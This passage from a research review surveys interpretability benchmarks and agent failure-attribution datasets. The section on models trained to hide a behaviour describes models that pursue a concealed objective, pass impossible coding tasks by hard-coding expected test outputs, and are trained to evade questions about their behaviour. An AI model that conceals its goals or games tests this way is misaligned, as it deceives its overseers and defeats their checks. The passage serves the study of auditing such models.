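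Gupta and colleagues used AUROC to compare five methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. An earlier comparison on circuits worked out by hand had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC did not differ significantly from attribution patching with integrated gradients, a faster method that estimates the effects of interventions.

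### MIB's two tracks

MIB, the source of the CPR and CMD scores, also applies discovery methods to ordinary language models. Participants in its circuit track submit the edges or components that matter for a task, while those in its causal-variable track submit the features that encode a specified variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. The four main tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school-level science questions. Mueller and colleagues fixed the counterfactual prompts in advance and keep a private test set for two public leaderboards. They tested Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small.

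The methods in the circuit track differ mainly in how much compute they need. Activation patching measures each edge's effect directly, but needs a separate run for every edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations. Attribution patching with integrated gradients repeats the estimate at several points between the original and the counterfactual. The form of it that interpolates between inputs did best on average.

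Nobody knows the true circuits of the four ordinary models, so Mueller and colleagues could score methods on them only by faithfulness, and could not say what the best attainable score was. They therefore trained a fifth model with a known circuit, in the style of InterpBench, for the Mary and John task, and computed AUROC over its edges. The table compares some of these scores with the CMD of the same methods on GPT-2.

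| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2, same task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes, a method without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
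| Activation patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Activation patching of each edge has the best CMD in the table and an AUROC below that of random scores. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and note that testing edges one at a time can miss their joint effects. These results show why a benchmark needs at least one model with a known answer, although the CMD and AUROC columns come from different models and so do not prove that CMD gives wrong circuits good scores. There was some warning in the CMD results for Qwen-2.5 on the same task, where activation patching did worse, at 0.49 against 0.15 to 0.18 for plain attribution patching. But only comparison with the known circuit could show that the method tended to rank true edges below false ones.

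In the causal-variable track, the best method was distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed causal model to learn directions in the activations. On the easier science questions with Llama-3.1, it reached 74 per cent agreement for the position of the answer, averaged over layers. Selecting from the model's ordinary dimensions gave 69 per cent, and selecting from sparse autoencoder features gave 55. All the methods did badly on the "carry the one" variable in addition problems, and on Gemma-2 they performed at chance. Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack this variable or store it in a form the methods miss, a question that planting the variable would settle.

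MIB's causal-variable track excludes every example that the model answers wrongly, so it tests only explanations of successes. This is another gap that matters for agents, and Mueller and colleagues mention failures as a possible extension.

*SAEBench* (2025) covers the features of sparse autoencoders instead of circuits. Among other things, it measures whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, whether people or programs can describe what a feature stands for, and whether switching features off removes particular knowledge. These properties are useful, but measuring them doesn't require a list of the features the model really uses. InterpBench can't supply such a list either, because Gupta and colleagues consider its networks too small, with too few features, to test sparse autoencoders meaningfully.

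### Models trained to hide a behaviour

Building a known circuit into a model is so far practical only for small networks. In large language models, researchers instead plant a behaviour and ask investigators to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to produce answers that the reward model, which scores answers during training, would rate highly. Four teams that did not know the objective then examined the model, and three found it. Their tools included sparse autoencoders.

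In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note that such games depend on finding people to play, who cannot play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces the teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the single target with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is praising Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Another is passing impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into the code.

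The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it and by training on invented documents that describe it. The resulting models often described the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to, using either ordinary fine-tuning on evasive answers or KTO, a method that also penalises revealing answers. They applied each combination of planting and concealment methods to 14 behaviours, which produced 56 models.

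The investigator could always chat with the target and received one extra set of tools per experiment. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful addition was an auxiliary model that wrote many text openings for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0 per cent.

Tools that use the model's internals helped less, and only on some targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO. Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, a model with a planted bias against AI regulation. They revealed features about regulation, and the investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. For the model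 that wrote test results into its code, they revealed features about competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions.

AuditBench scores investigators against a description of the planted behaviour. An investigator that correctly guesses the behaviour from conversation alone scores as well as one that has found the responsible components, and the benchmark does not penalise a wrong account of the internals. AuditBench therefore measures whether a tool helps an auditor find out what a model does, but not whether a mechanistic explanation is correct.

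### Planting a failure in an agent

None of these benchmarks runs the planted model as an agent, but their methods suggest three ways to do so. The simplest is to plant a trigger in an observation. A researcher could train the refund agent to refuse whenever an order record contains a certain warehouse code. To check that the code really is the trigger, the researcher needs two rates, which Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define for planted behaviours in general:

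$$r = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{code present}) \qquad\qquad r_c = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{code removed})$$

The agent should refuse often when a record contains the trigger code and rarely when an otherwise identical record lacks it. If it refuses often in both cases, it has learned to refuse regardless of the code. Planting a trigger would establish which input the agent relied on, the ground truth that Aghzal and colleagues lacked in their study of web agents. It would not identify the attention heads involved. The agent could read the code at step 2 and refuse at step 6, so the benchmark could also test whether an explanation traces the refusal back over several steps.

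A researcher could instead train a model to have a particular habit in its decisions or tool use. The nearest existing example, *Pando* (2026), fine-tuned language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. A randomly chosen decision tree determines each answer, so the researchers know exactly which fields matter. For the refund agent, the fields could include the price and the age of the order, and the decision could be whether to call the payment tool. Supplying the fields in separate tool results would make the decision depend on the trajectory.

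The rule has to be in the weights, not the prompt. *Pando* explains that a method could otherwise read the rule in the prompt instead of recovering what the model has learned. An agent may also write the rule into its own notes and later read it back, so the benchmark's designer would have to search the notes for it.

A small policy with a known circuit would provide the most complete ground truth. A RASP program for the refund decision could find the time limit, find the age of the purchase and compare them. The researcher could build in a defect, such as reading the first limit in the prompt when a later memo has replaced it, and could add a backup path. If a model were trained to implement this program, as in InterpBench, explanations could be scored on edges, steps and inputs at once.

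However, the strictness penalty covers only the training inputs. An agent's actions determine its later inputs, so one odd refund could lead to a prompt on which components that were idle in training start to affect the output. The researcher would have to collect prompts from the policy's own runs, add them to the training data, and repeat this until the circuit held throughout the runs. Such a policy would also be far too simple to read a website. Researchers could use it to test whether a method can trace a cause through several steps, but not whether the method works on a large model.

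### The objection that planted mechanisms are artificial

This evidence is of limited use if planted mechanisms differ from those that arise in ordinary training, and there is good reason to worry that they do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a single behaviour changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Adding an amplified version of this change to the activations often makes the model reveal what it learned. Interpretability methods may therefore look good because the planting method left traces that are easy to detect.

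In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They used seven training methods to make 61 models of about a billion parameters, planting three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then trained 96 "student" models on answers from models with a planted behaviour or from models prompted to show it.

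One of their tests used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles helped identify the behaviour in 41.1 per cent of attempts on directly trained models, but only 16.3 per cent on students of such models. The rate was 10.8 per cent when the researchers had worked the behaviour into the model's original training on preferred and rejected answers, a method probably closer to how unwanted behaviours arise. The ranking of the training methods varied by behaviour. Mixing in unrelated training data, a common remedy, lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

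Artificial planting can also make a mechanism harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 *Pando* models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's. They retrained the models with a gentler method, direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, then improved most on the models that had regained the most knowledge and chat quality. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These are correlations in small models, but they are evidence against the assumption that artificial models are always easier to interpret.

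The best reply to the objection depends on that assumption. Gupta and colleagues and *Pando* both argue that a planted model is a favourable case, so a method that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a real one. This is a fair reason to take failures seriously, and neither paper claims that success will carry over. But a method can also fail because of how researchers planted the mechanism. InterpBench may be an example. Gupta and colleagues trained its networks to perfect scores, which may be why the gradients are very small, and they suggest that the small gradients may explain why plain attribution patching did badly. MIB's results weaken this explanation. On its known circuit, which Mueller and colleagues trained in a similar way, plain attribution patching scored 0.73 to 0.78, no worse than the version with integrated gradients over inputs.

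The better response is to plant the same mechanism in several ways and trust only the results that hold across them. Szablewski and colleagues recommend this, along with matching the strength of the behaviour and including student models, which are cheap to make and hard to interpret. For agents, the students could learn from the recorded trajectories of a planted agent. Wang, Bau and Wallace add a way to limit the damage, which is to average the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

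$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

A lower $q$ restores more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so the researcher has to measure both.

Such damage would be especially troublesome in an agent, because an agent that has lost some general ability will also fail tasks for reasons nobody planted. Undamaged models have faults too. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing faults, and they acknowledge that an investigator may report a real problem that is missing from the answer key. To avoid marking such reports as wrong, a benchmark could run the original agent on the same tasks and score only the failures that are unique to the modified agent.

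## Tests of whether faithfulness scores pick the right mechanism

Nobody has a list of the true components of an ordinary language model, so researchers usually judge an explanation by its faithfulness score or its agreement with a published circuit. Several groups have checked how reliable these two standards are.

### How the ablation method changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit of 26 heads reaches 87 per cent of GPT-2's performance on the sentence about Mary and John. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with slightly different methods. Some scores were above 100 per cent and others were below zero. A negative score means that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

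| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Switch off connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Take replacement activations from one other prompt (resampling) instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every position in the text instead of only at specified positions | Lower |
| Compute the average replacement from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages | Substantially higher |

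Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so a test that switches off connections by position fits their claim best. That test gave a median score well over 100 per cent, which Miller and colleagues find concerning.

The order of averaging matters because each score is divided by the model's logit difference, which is small on some prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the two prompts' scores, 75 and 200 per cent, gives 137.5 per cent. On real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

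Replacement activations can also push the model towards a wrong answer. One published circuit locates where Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports a player is famous for. Replacing the whole model's activations with averages gave roughly the 33 per cent accuracy expected from guessing. When the replacements came from a prompt about a player of another sport, accuracy fell to zero for both the fully replaced model and the circuit, because the replacements carried the name of the wrong sport.

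Even in a compiled model, the true circuit depends on the method used to replace ablated activations. In the Tracr program that computes the share of letters that are "x", one connection supplies the attention head only with the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection appears unnecessary, whereas setting it to zero destroys the information and makes the connection necessary. An earlier comparison tested three discovery methods that rely on resampling but graded them against the circuit required under zeroing, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit required under resampling and had all three methods ablate connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

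A benchmark for agents therefore has to build its answer key with its own replacement method and publish the two together. It should also include replacements that do not favour a particular action. If a researcher replaces the refund agent's activations outside the circuit with activations from a run that granted a refund, a low score could mean that the circuit lacks a component or that the replacements pushed the agent towards granting the refund.

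### Statistical tests of six circuits

It is not obvious whether a faithfulness score of 87 per cent should count as a pass. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the percentage with three strict tests.

The test of *equivalence* asks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the model's on a random prompt, the hypothesis is

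$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon$$

With the researchers' tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the circuit should outperform the full model on between 40 and 60 per cent of prompts. The *independence* test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's. If the two still vary together, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit. To test *minimality*, the researchers add random paths to the circuit, assume that these do nothing useful, and measure how much the score changes when they cut a connection in one of them. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if cutting it changes the score no more than that.

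Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had found by hand in trained models, the induction circuit did best, passing the tests of independence and minimality. This circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". A circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation passed only minimality. The GPT-2 circuit for Mary and John failed all three tests, as did a GPT-2 circuit for "greater than", which completes a sentence about a war with an end year later than the start year.

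A circuit that fails these tests may still be useful. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one that is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half passes. The minimality test removes one connection at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, so it can wrongly treat backup connections as unnecessary. This may explain part of the result for the Mary and John circuit.

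Passing can be weak evidence too. A circuit passes the tests of equivalence and independence when they do not reject the hypothesis, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. This is a particular risk for agents that rarely fail. If a benchmark contains only 20 wrong refunds, a poor explanation may pass because there are too few examples to reject it.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a more lenient standard. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent of the model's size. Yet the researchers could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth in the other, with little loss of faithfulness. Switching off all of GPT-2 also did less damage on these two tasks than switching off the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers replaced activations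 with values from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of its quality by itself.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

These studies leave open whether faithfulness at least ranks explanations in the right order, which a leaderboard needs. Geng and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They were concerned that switching off the rest of a model changes the inputs to the remaining components, which they call *context distortion*. A circuit might then score highly because it performs well on the distorted inputs, not because it reproduces what the model normally does. If so, a better search for circuits would not help, because it would still maximise the wrong quantity. They call this mismatch an *objective-level recovery gap*.

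They measured two things for every circuit $S$. The first is faithfulness on 100 validation prompts,

$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $p_M$ and $p_{S,a}$ are the output probabilities of the model and the circuit, $a$ is the replacement method, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The second is held-out behaviour $Q(S)$, the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit agrees with the intact model, including the model's mistakes. The greater-than task is an exception, because $Q$ there is the share of predicted years that are late enough. The researchers always measured $Q$ with resampling, whatever method they used for $F$. They then compared pairs of circuits of equal size. A pair is *misranked* if circuit $B$ has the higher $Q$ but circuit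 $W$ has the higher $F$.

The first experiment used no discovery method. The researchers took 14 known circuits, ten from InterpBench and four from published studies of trained models, and replaced anywhere from one component to 75 per cent of the components with others. With resampling ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of the pairs of edited circuits on the four published tasks, and 0.7 to 16.3 per cent on InterpBench. The results were far worse with zero ablation. On the greater-than task, faithfulness misranked 53.4 per cent of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, and in those pairs the circuit with the higher score had a $Q$ 25.52 points lower on average.

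The second experiment used circuits from four automated methods. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four published tasks, with the average loss of $Q$ among those pairs in brackets.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
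| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The researchers tried two other formulas for faithfulness, the logit difference and a difference in probabilities. But in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on these tasks, the worse circuit still scored higher under all three formulas.

To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals in place of the replacements. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 random selections per pair, which made a reversal easier to find. Interpreting the count also requires knowing how often the same search overturns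 a correct ranking. Still, the result is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher.

The evidence for a serious gap is stronger for zeros than for resampling. With resampling, the average losses for circuits from automated methods were below 2 points, and 1 point is one prompt in a test set of 100, so many of these reversals may be close to ties. Some losses were larger among the edited circuits, averaging 4.01 points on an acronym-completion task and 11.63 points on one InterpBench task, although the median over the four published tasks was 1 point. The largest losses arise when $F$ uses zeros and $Q$ uses resampling. By Miller and colleagues' argument, the circuit has a different task under each method, so some disagreement is expected. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, $Q$ does not identify the true mechanism either, because a circuit can give the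 model's answers for other reasons. The published circuit for Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34 per cent of answers, and several automated methods found circuits that did better on average.

$Q$ is useful for agents because it gives credit for reproducing mistakes, as an explanation of a failure should. A benchmark could check whether the circuit takes the agent's wrong action on failed steps that the researcher did not use to find the circuit. Context distortion is probably worse in agents than in these short prompts. Components outside the circuit may track the tool's format, and replacing their signals could produce a malformed command even if the circuit contains everything that decides whether to refund. A benchmark could reduce this problem by scoring the choice among a few valid actions instead of the command's full text.

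### Published explanations as an answer key

Another way to score an explanation is to compare it with what experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on six published circuits, including two for the Mary and John task in different models and one for keeping track of which object is in which box. They gave Claude Opus 4.1, working as a research agent, the list of components in each circuit. It ran patching experiments and inspected attention until it could describe what each component does, then grouped components with similar functions. GPT-5 compared the descriptions with those in the original papers.

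The agent's answers were often close to the experts', but so were those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. The researchers also found that agreement with the papers was a doubtful measure of quality.

The published descriptions were sometimes inaccurate. For example, an earlier study had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent did not find this pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that copied the published label would have scored better than one that correctly reported what the head does.

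Claude could also list the heads in the GPT-2 circuit for Mary and John, and their functions, from memory, without any experimental results. Haklay and colleagues tested how much it relied on memory by mixing random noise into the results for that circuit. Its accuracy fell substantially only when the mixture was more than 70 per cent noise. The fall means that Claude used the results, but its resistance to lower levels of noise could come from memory or from an ability to interpret noisy results.

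As an alternative that needs no published answers, Haklay and colleagues propose to test whether components are interchangeable. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The weights of a head fall into a part that determines where it attends (KQ) and a part that determines what it writes (OV). The researchers swapped each part separately and defined the distance between two heads as

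$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the predicted next token. A good grouping places heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. The *silhouette score* expresses this on a scale from −1 to 1. On the five tasks for which the researchers report it, the experts' groups scored 0.02 to 0.21 and random groups −0.28 to −0.18. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. Groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' on four of the five tasks, but not on Pythia-160M.

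This test scores only how an agent groups the heads, so an agent could group them correctly and lose no points for being wrong about what they do. Heads with the same function in different layers may also fail the swap because they receive differently encoded inputs. The test is best seen as a supplement, and Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept. For a benchmark of agent failures, the main lesson of their study is to keep the answer key private and create new failures regularly, since language models may learn any published explanation.

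### Several explanations that all pass

A more basic problem with comparing explanations to a single answer key is that more than one explanation may pass every available test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the test of causal abstraction, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

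More algorithms can compute the same function than one might expect. For example, "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true" can be computed as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". They always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values, so only evidence about those values can distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues found that this evidence can also be ambiguous.

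Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about causal abstraction. Testing whether a network implements an algorithm requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm, so passing the test is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm. A powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. For the refund agent, it could calculate the time limit from raw information about the memo even if the agent never did. Most researchers avoid this problem by using linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that linearity is an assumption about how models store information, not part of the definition of causal abstraction. A benchmark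 that accepts causal variables as answers therefore has to restrict the permitted maps in advance and justify the restriction.

It is less clear how severe the problem is in large models, where nobody can list every explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a way to measure it for circuits. Two different circuits that both stay within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the model's performance make the explanation non-unique, and their overlap shows how different they are:

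$$\text{IoU}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|E(C_1) \cap E(C_2)|}{|E(C_1) \cup E(C_2)|}$$

Here $E(C)$ is the set of connections in circuit $C$. Two circuits of ten connections that share only two have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11. If both are faithful but the answer key contains only one, the other would have a precision of 20 per cent.

Such pairs can arise because the model actually has several mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which parallel pathways wrote the same answer during step-by-step reasoning. The paper also explains why the direction of patching matters in such cases. In the invented refund agent, path A or path B alone is almost enough to cause a refusal. Removing either one barely lowers the probability of refusal, so both look unimportant. If a researcher starts with both paths switched off and restores one, the probability rises from about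 0.10 to 0.80 or more, so both look important. The pattern reverses when two components are needed together, such as one that reads the age of a purchase and one that reads the limit. Removing either prevents the refusal, but restoring only one has no effect. A benchmark for agents should require patching in both directions, since Aghzal and colleagues found that half of their agent's valid choices had a second source in the prompt.

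If several mechanisms are active, the correct answer includes all of them, and a completeness test can require that. Choosing between competing explanations requires new evidence. Suppose one explanation attributes a refusal to the 14-day memo and another attributes it to the agent's earlier refusals. Both predict the original failure, but they predict different responses to a prompt with the same earlier refusals and a 30-day memo. A benchmark should therefore score predictions on cases like this that participants have not seen.

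### Null baselines and validity checks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. They found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, an older language model, after its trained weights were replaced with random ones. A probe on this randomised network did better than expected at telling whether a film review was positive. Researchers can correct for this by applying the same method to a randomised network and counting only what the trained network adds. For probing, this correction eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller.

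*The Dead Salmons* calls this comparison a low bar because it does not help choose between explanations of a trained network. An agent with random weights would also be too easy a control, since it would produce gibberish and never reach a refund decision. A harder control would be a failure the model did not cause, such as a refund blocked by a payment service outage. If a method still names a set of attention heads as the cause, that is a false alarm. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests randomising only one block of the network, which could show whether an explanation depends on the part it names.

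*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) applied three checks to circuits found by a program that had learned to remove connections from GPT-2. *Necessity* means that the behaviour collapses when the circuit is removed. *Specificity* means that a random set of connections of the same size is not faithful. The third check is whether the circuit contains the components that earlier researchers had named. On seven behaviours the program was not trained on, removing the circuit almost eliminated the behaviour, and the random sets had a faithfulness of 0.00. For the six behaviours with published components, each circuit contained all of those components or all but one.

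The necessity check is useful because it tests completeness with little compute. It corresponds to choosing the whole circuit as the set $K$ in Wang and colleagues' formula. The invented explanation that names only path A would fail it. The other two checks are easier to pass. The circuits kept 480 to 1,175 of about 32,000 connections, and a random set of that size may not connect the prompt to the output. Shi and colleagues set a harder standard by building their random circuits from complete paths. A circuit with hundreds of connections can also include most of the published components just by including many of the model's 144 heads, so the benchmark should report how many other components the circuit contains.

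Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want researchers to develop such checks into shared guidelines. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that could not be compared. Lan and colleagues' draft guidelines include trying new and counterfactual inputs, reporting unfavourable cases, running null baselines, confirming correlations by intervention, and repeating patching with several kinds of prompt. They warn against treating the list as proof of correctness. For agents, the list would also need an entry on sampling whole runs, because two prompts from the same run share most of their text, so they are not independent tests of an explanation.

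## Failure causes labelled by people and model judges

When an ordinary agent fails, nobody has planted the cause, so a person or a language model usually reads the transcript afterwards and marks what went wrong. Benchmarks made of these labels could supply the step at which a run failed, which is where a mechanistic explanation would start, but only if the labels mark causes and not just things that look like mistakes.

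### One decisive error per run

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 teams of language-model agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, each for a different question, and each team contributed one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. Each label names the agent responsible, the decisive step and the reason.

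The definition of a decisive step is counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, keep every earlier step, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. Call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

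If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Taken literally, the definition always selects the first mistake in a run, even one from which the agent recovered, because the later steps are corrected too. Suppose the refund agent misspells the customer's name in a search, notices, searches again, and then refunds the wrong kettle. If someone corrects the spelling and everything after it, the run succeeds. The misspelling is therefore decisive, and the definition selects it because it comes first. To identify the mistake that mattered, a researcher would have to correct one step and let the agent continue on its own.

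The annotators worked from the logs instead, and sometimes visited the websites an agent had used. Their guidelines, which also differ from the formula, required them to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then a step by that agent, even if no agent had made an obvious mistake. The guidelines also allowed "some subjectivity". Three experts spent about 84 hours on the task, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, so the final labels do not show where they had differed.

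Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could find the labelled steps. Later papers quote its best results as 25.5 per cent on the algorithm-generated runs and 8.8 per cent on the hand-crafted ones, but only the first was obtained by giving the model the correct answer to the question the agents were trying to solve. In both cases the model read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step it flagged as wrong. Without the correct answer, it scored 15.3 per cent on the algorithm-generated runs. With the answer, it scored 7.0 per cent on the hand-crafted runs.

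Accuracy fell as runs got longer, and came close to zero on runs of 93 to 130 steps. But across the hand-crafted runs as a whole, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. A developer could use that to decide which agent to work on first, even though the methods often name the wrong step in individual runs.

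### Kinds of failure

MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, classifies whole runs instead of single steps. They derived its 14 failure modes from about 150 transcripts and sorted them into problems with the system's design, coordination between agents, and checking the result. The people who applied the taxonomy reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

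*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model assigned the labels in the larger collection of 1,642 runs. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the model's labels matched those of experts 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is more informative than raw agreement when most failure modes are rare, because an annotator who never reports a rare mode will still be right about it in most runs. *Ask Your Advisor* also warns that several coordination failures can occur only if agents communicate, so a system whose agents rarely communicate will seem to have fewer of them.

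*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) labels both the kind of failure and the step where it occurred. The benchmark has 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including online retail, cloud-service incidents and web research. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those the agent later corrected. They then chose the *critical failure*, the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. Three people independently labelled 30 runs, and their agreement had an average kappa of 0.89.

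By this definition, the refund agent's misspelling would not count. Barke and colleagues found a similar case in Who&When, where the label marks an error that the agents recovered from by switching from web browsing to local files. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. But "did not recover" describes a single run, and agents sample their actions, so another attempt from the same point might have recovered. A transcript cannot show how often that would happen.

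AgentRx's nine categories help with the closed-system problem because they separate out failures the model could hardly have avoided. Safety filters or access restrictions were the critical failure in 20.5 per cent of runs on Magentic-One, and connection problems were the critical failure in 14.3 per cent of runs on the cloud-service system. Such runs could serve as the controls a benchmark needs to catch false alarms.

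Barke and colleagues also built a program that finds critical failures. It writes checks from the tool descriptions, the company's rules and the run so far, then tests each step against them. For example, when an agent reports 11 available T-shirts, the program recounts them in the tool's output. A language model receives the violations and names the critical step. The method raised accuracy from 29.9 to 42.7 per cent on the retail runs and from 32.6 to 36.4 per cent on Magentic-One. Accuracy was 82.5 per cent on the cloud-service runs, but half of those runs had three steps or fewer.

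The program could verify that an agent had misreported a number by comparing it with the tool's output, but it was less reliable at identifying causes. In one Magentic-One run, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and made plans that relied on it. The program instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run at step 51. The block was a real problem, but it resulted from the earlier mistake, so someone who began a mechanistic analysis at step 51 would be studying the wrong decision.

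### When experts disagree

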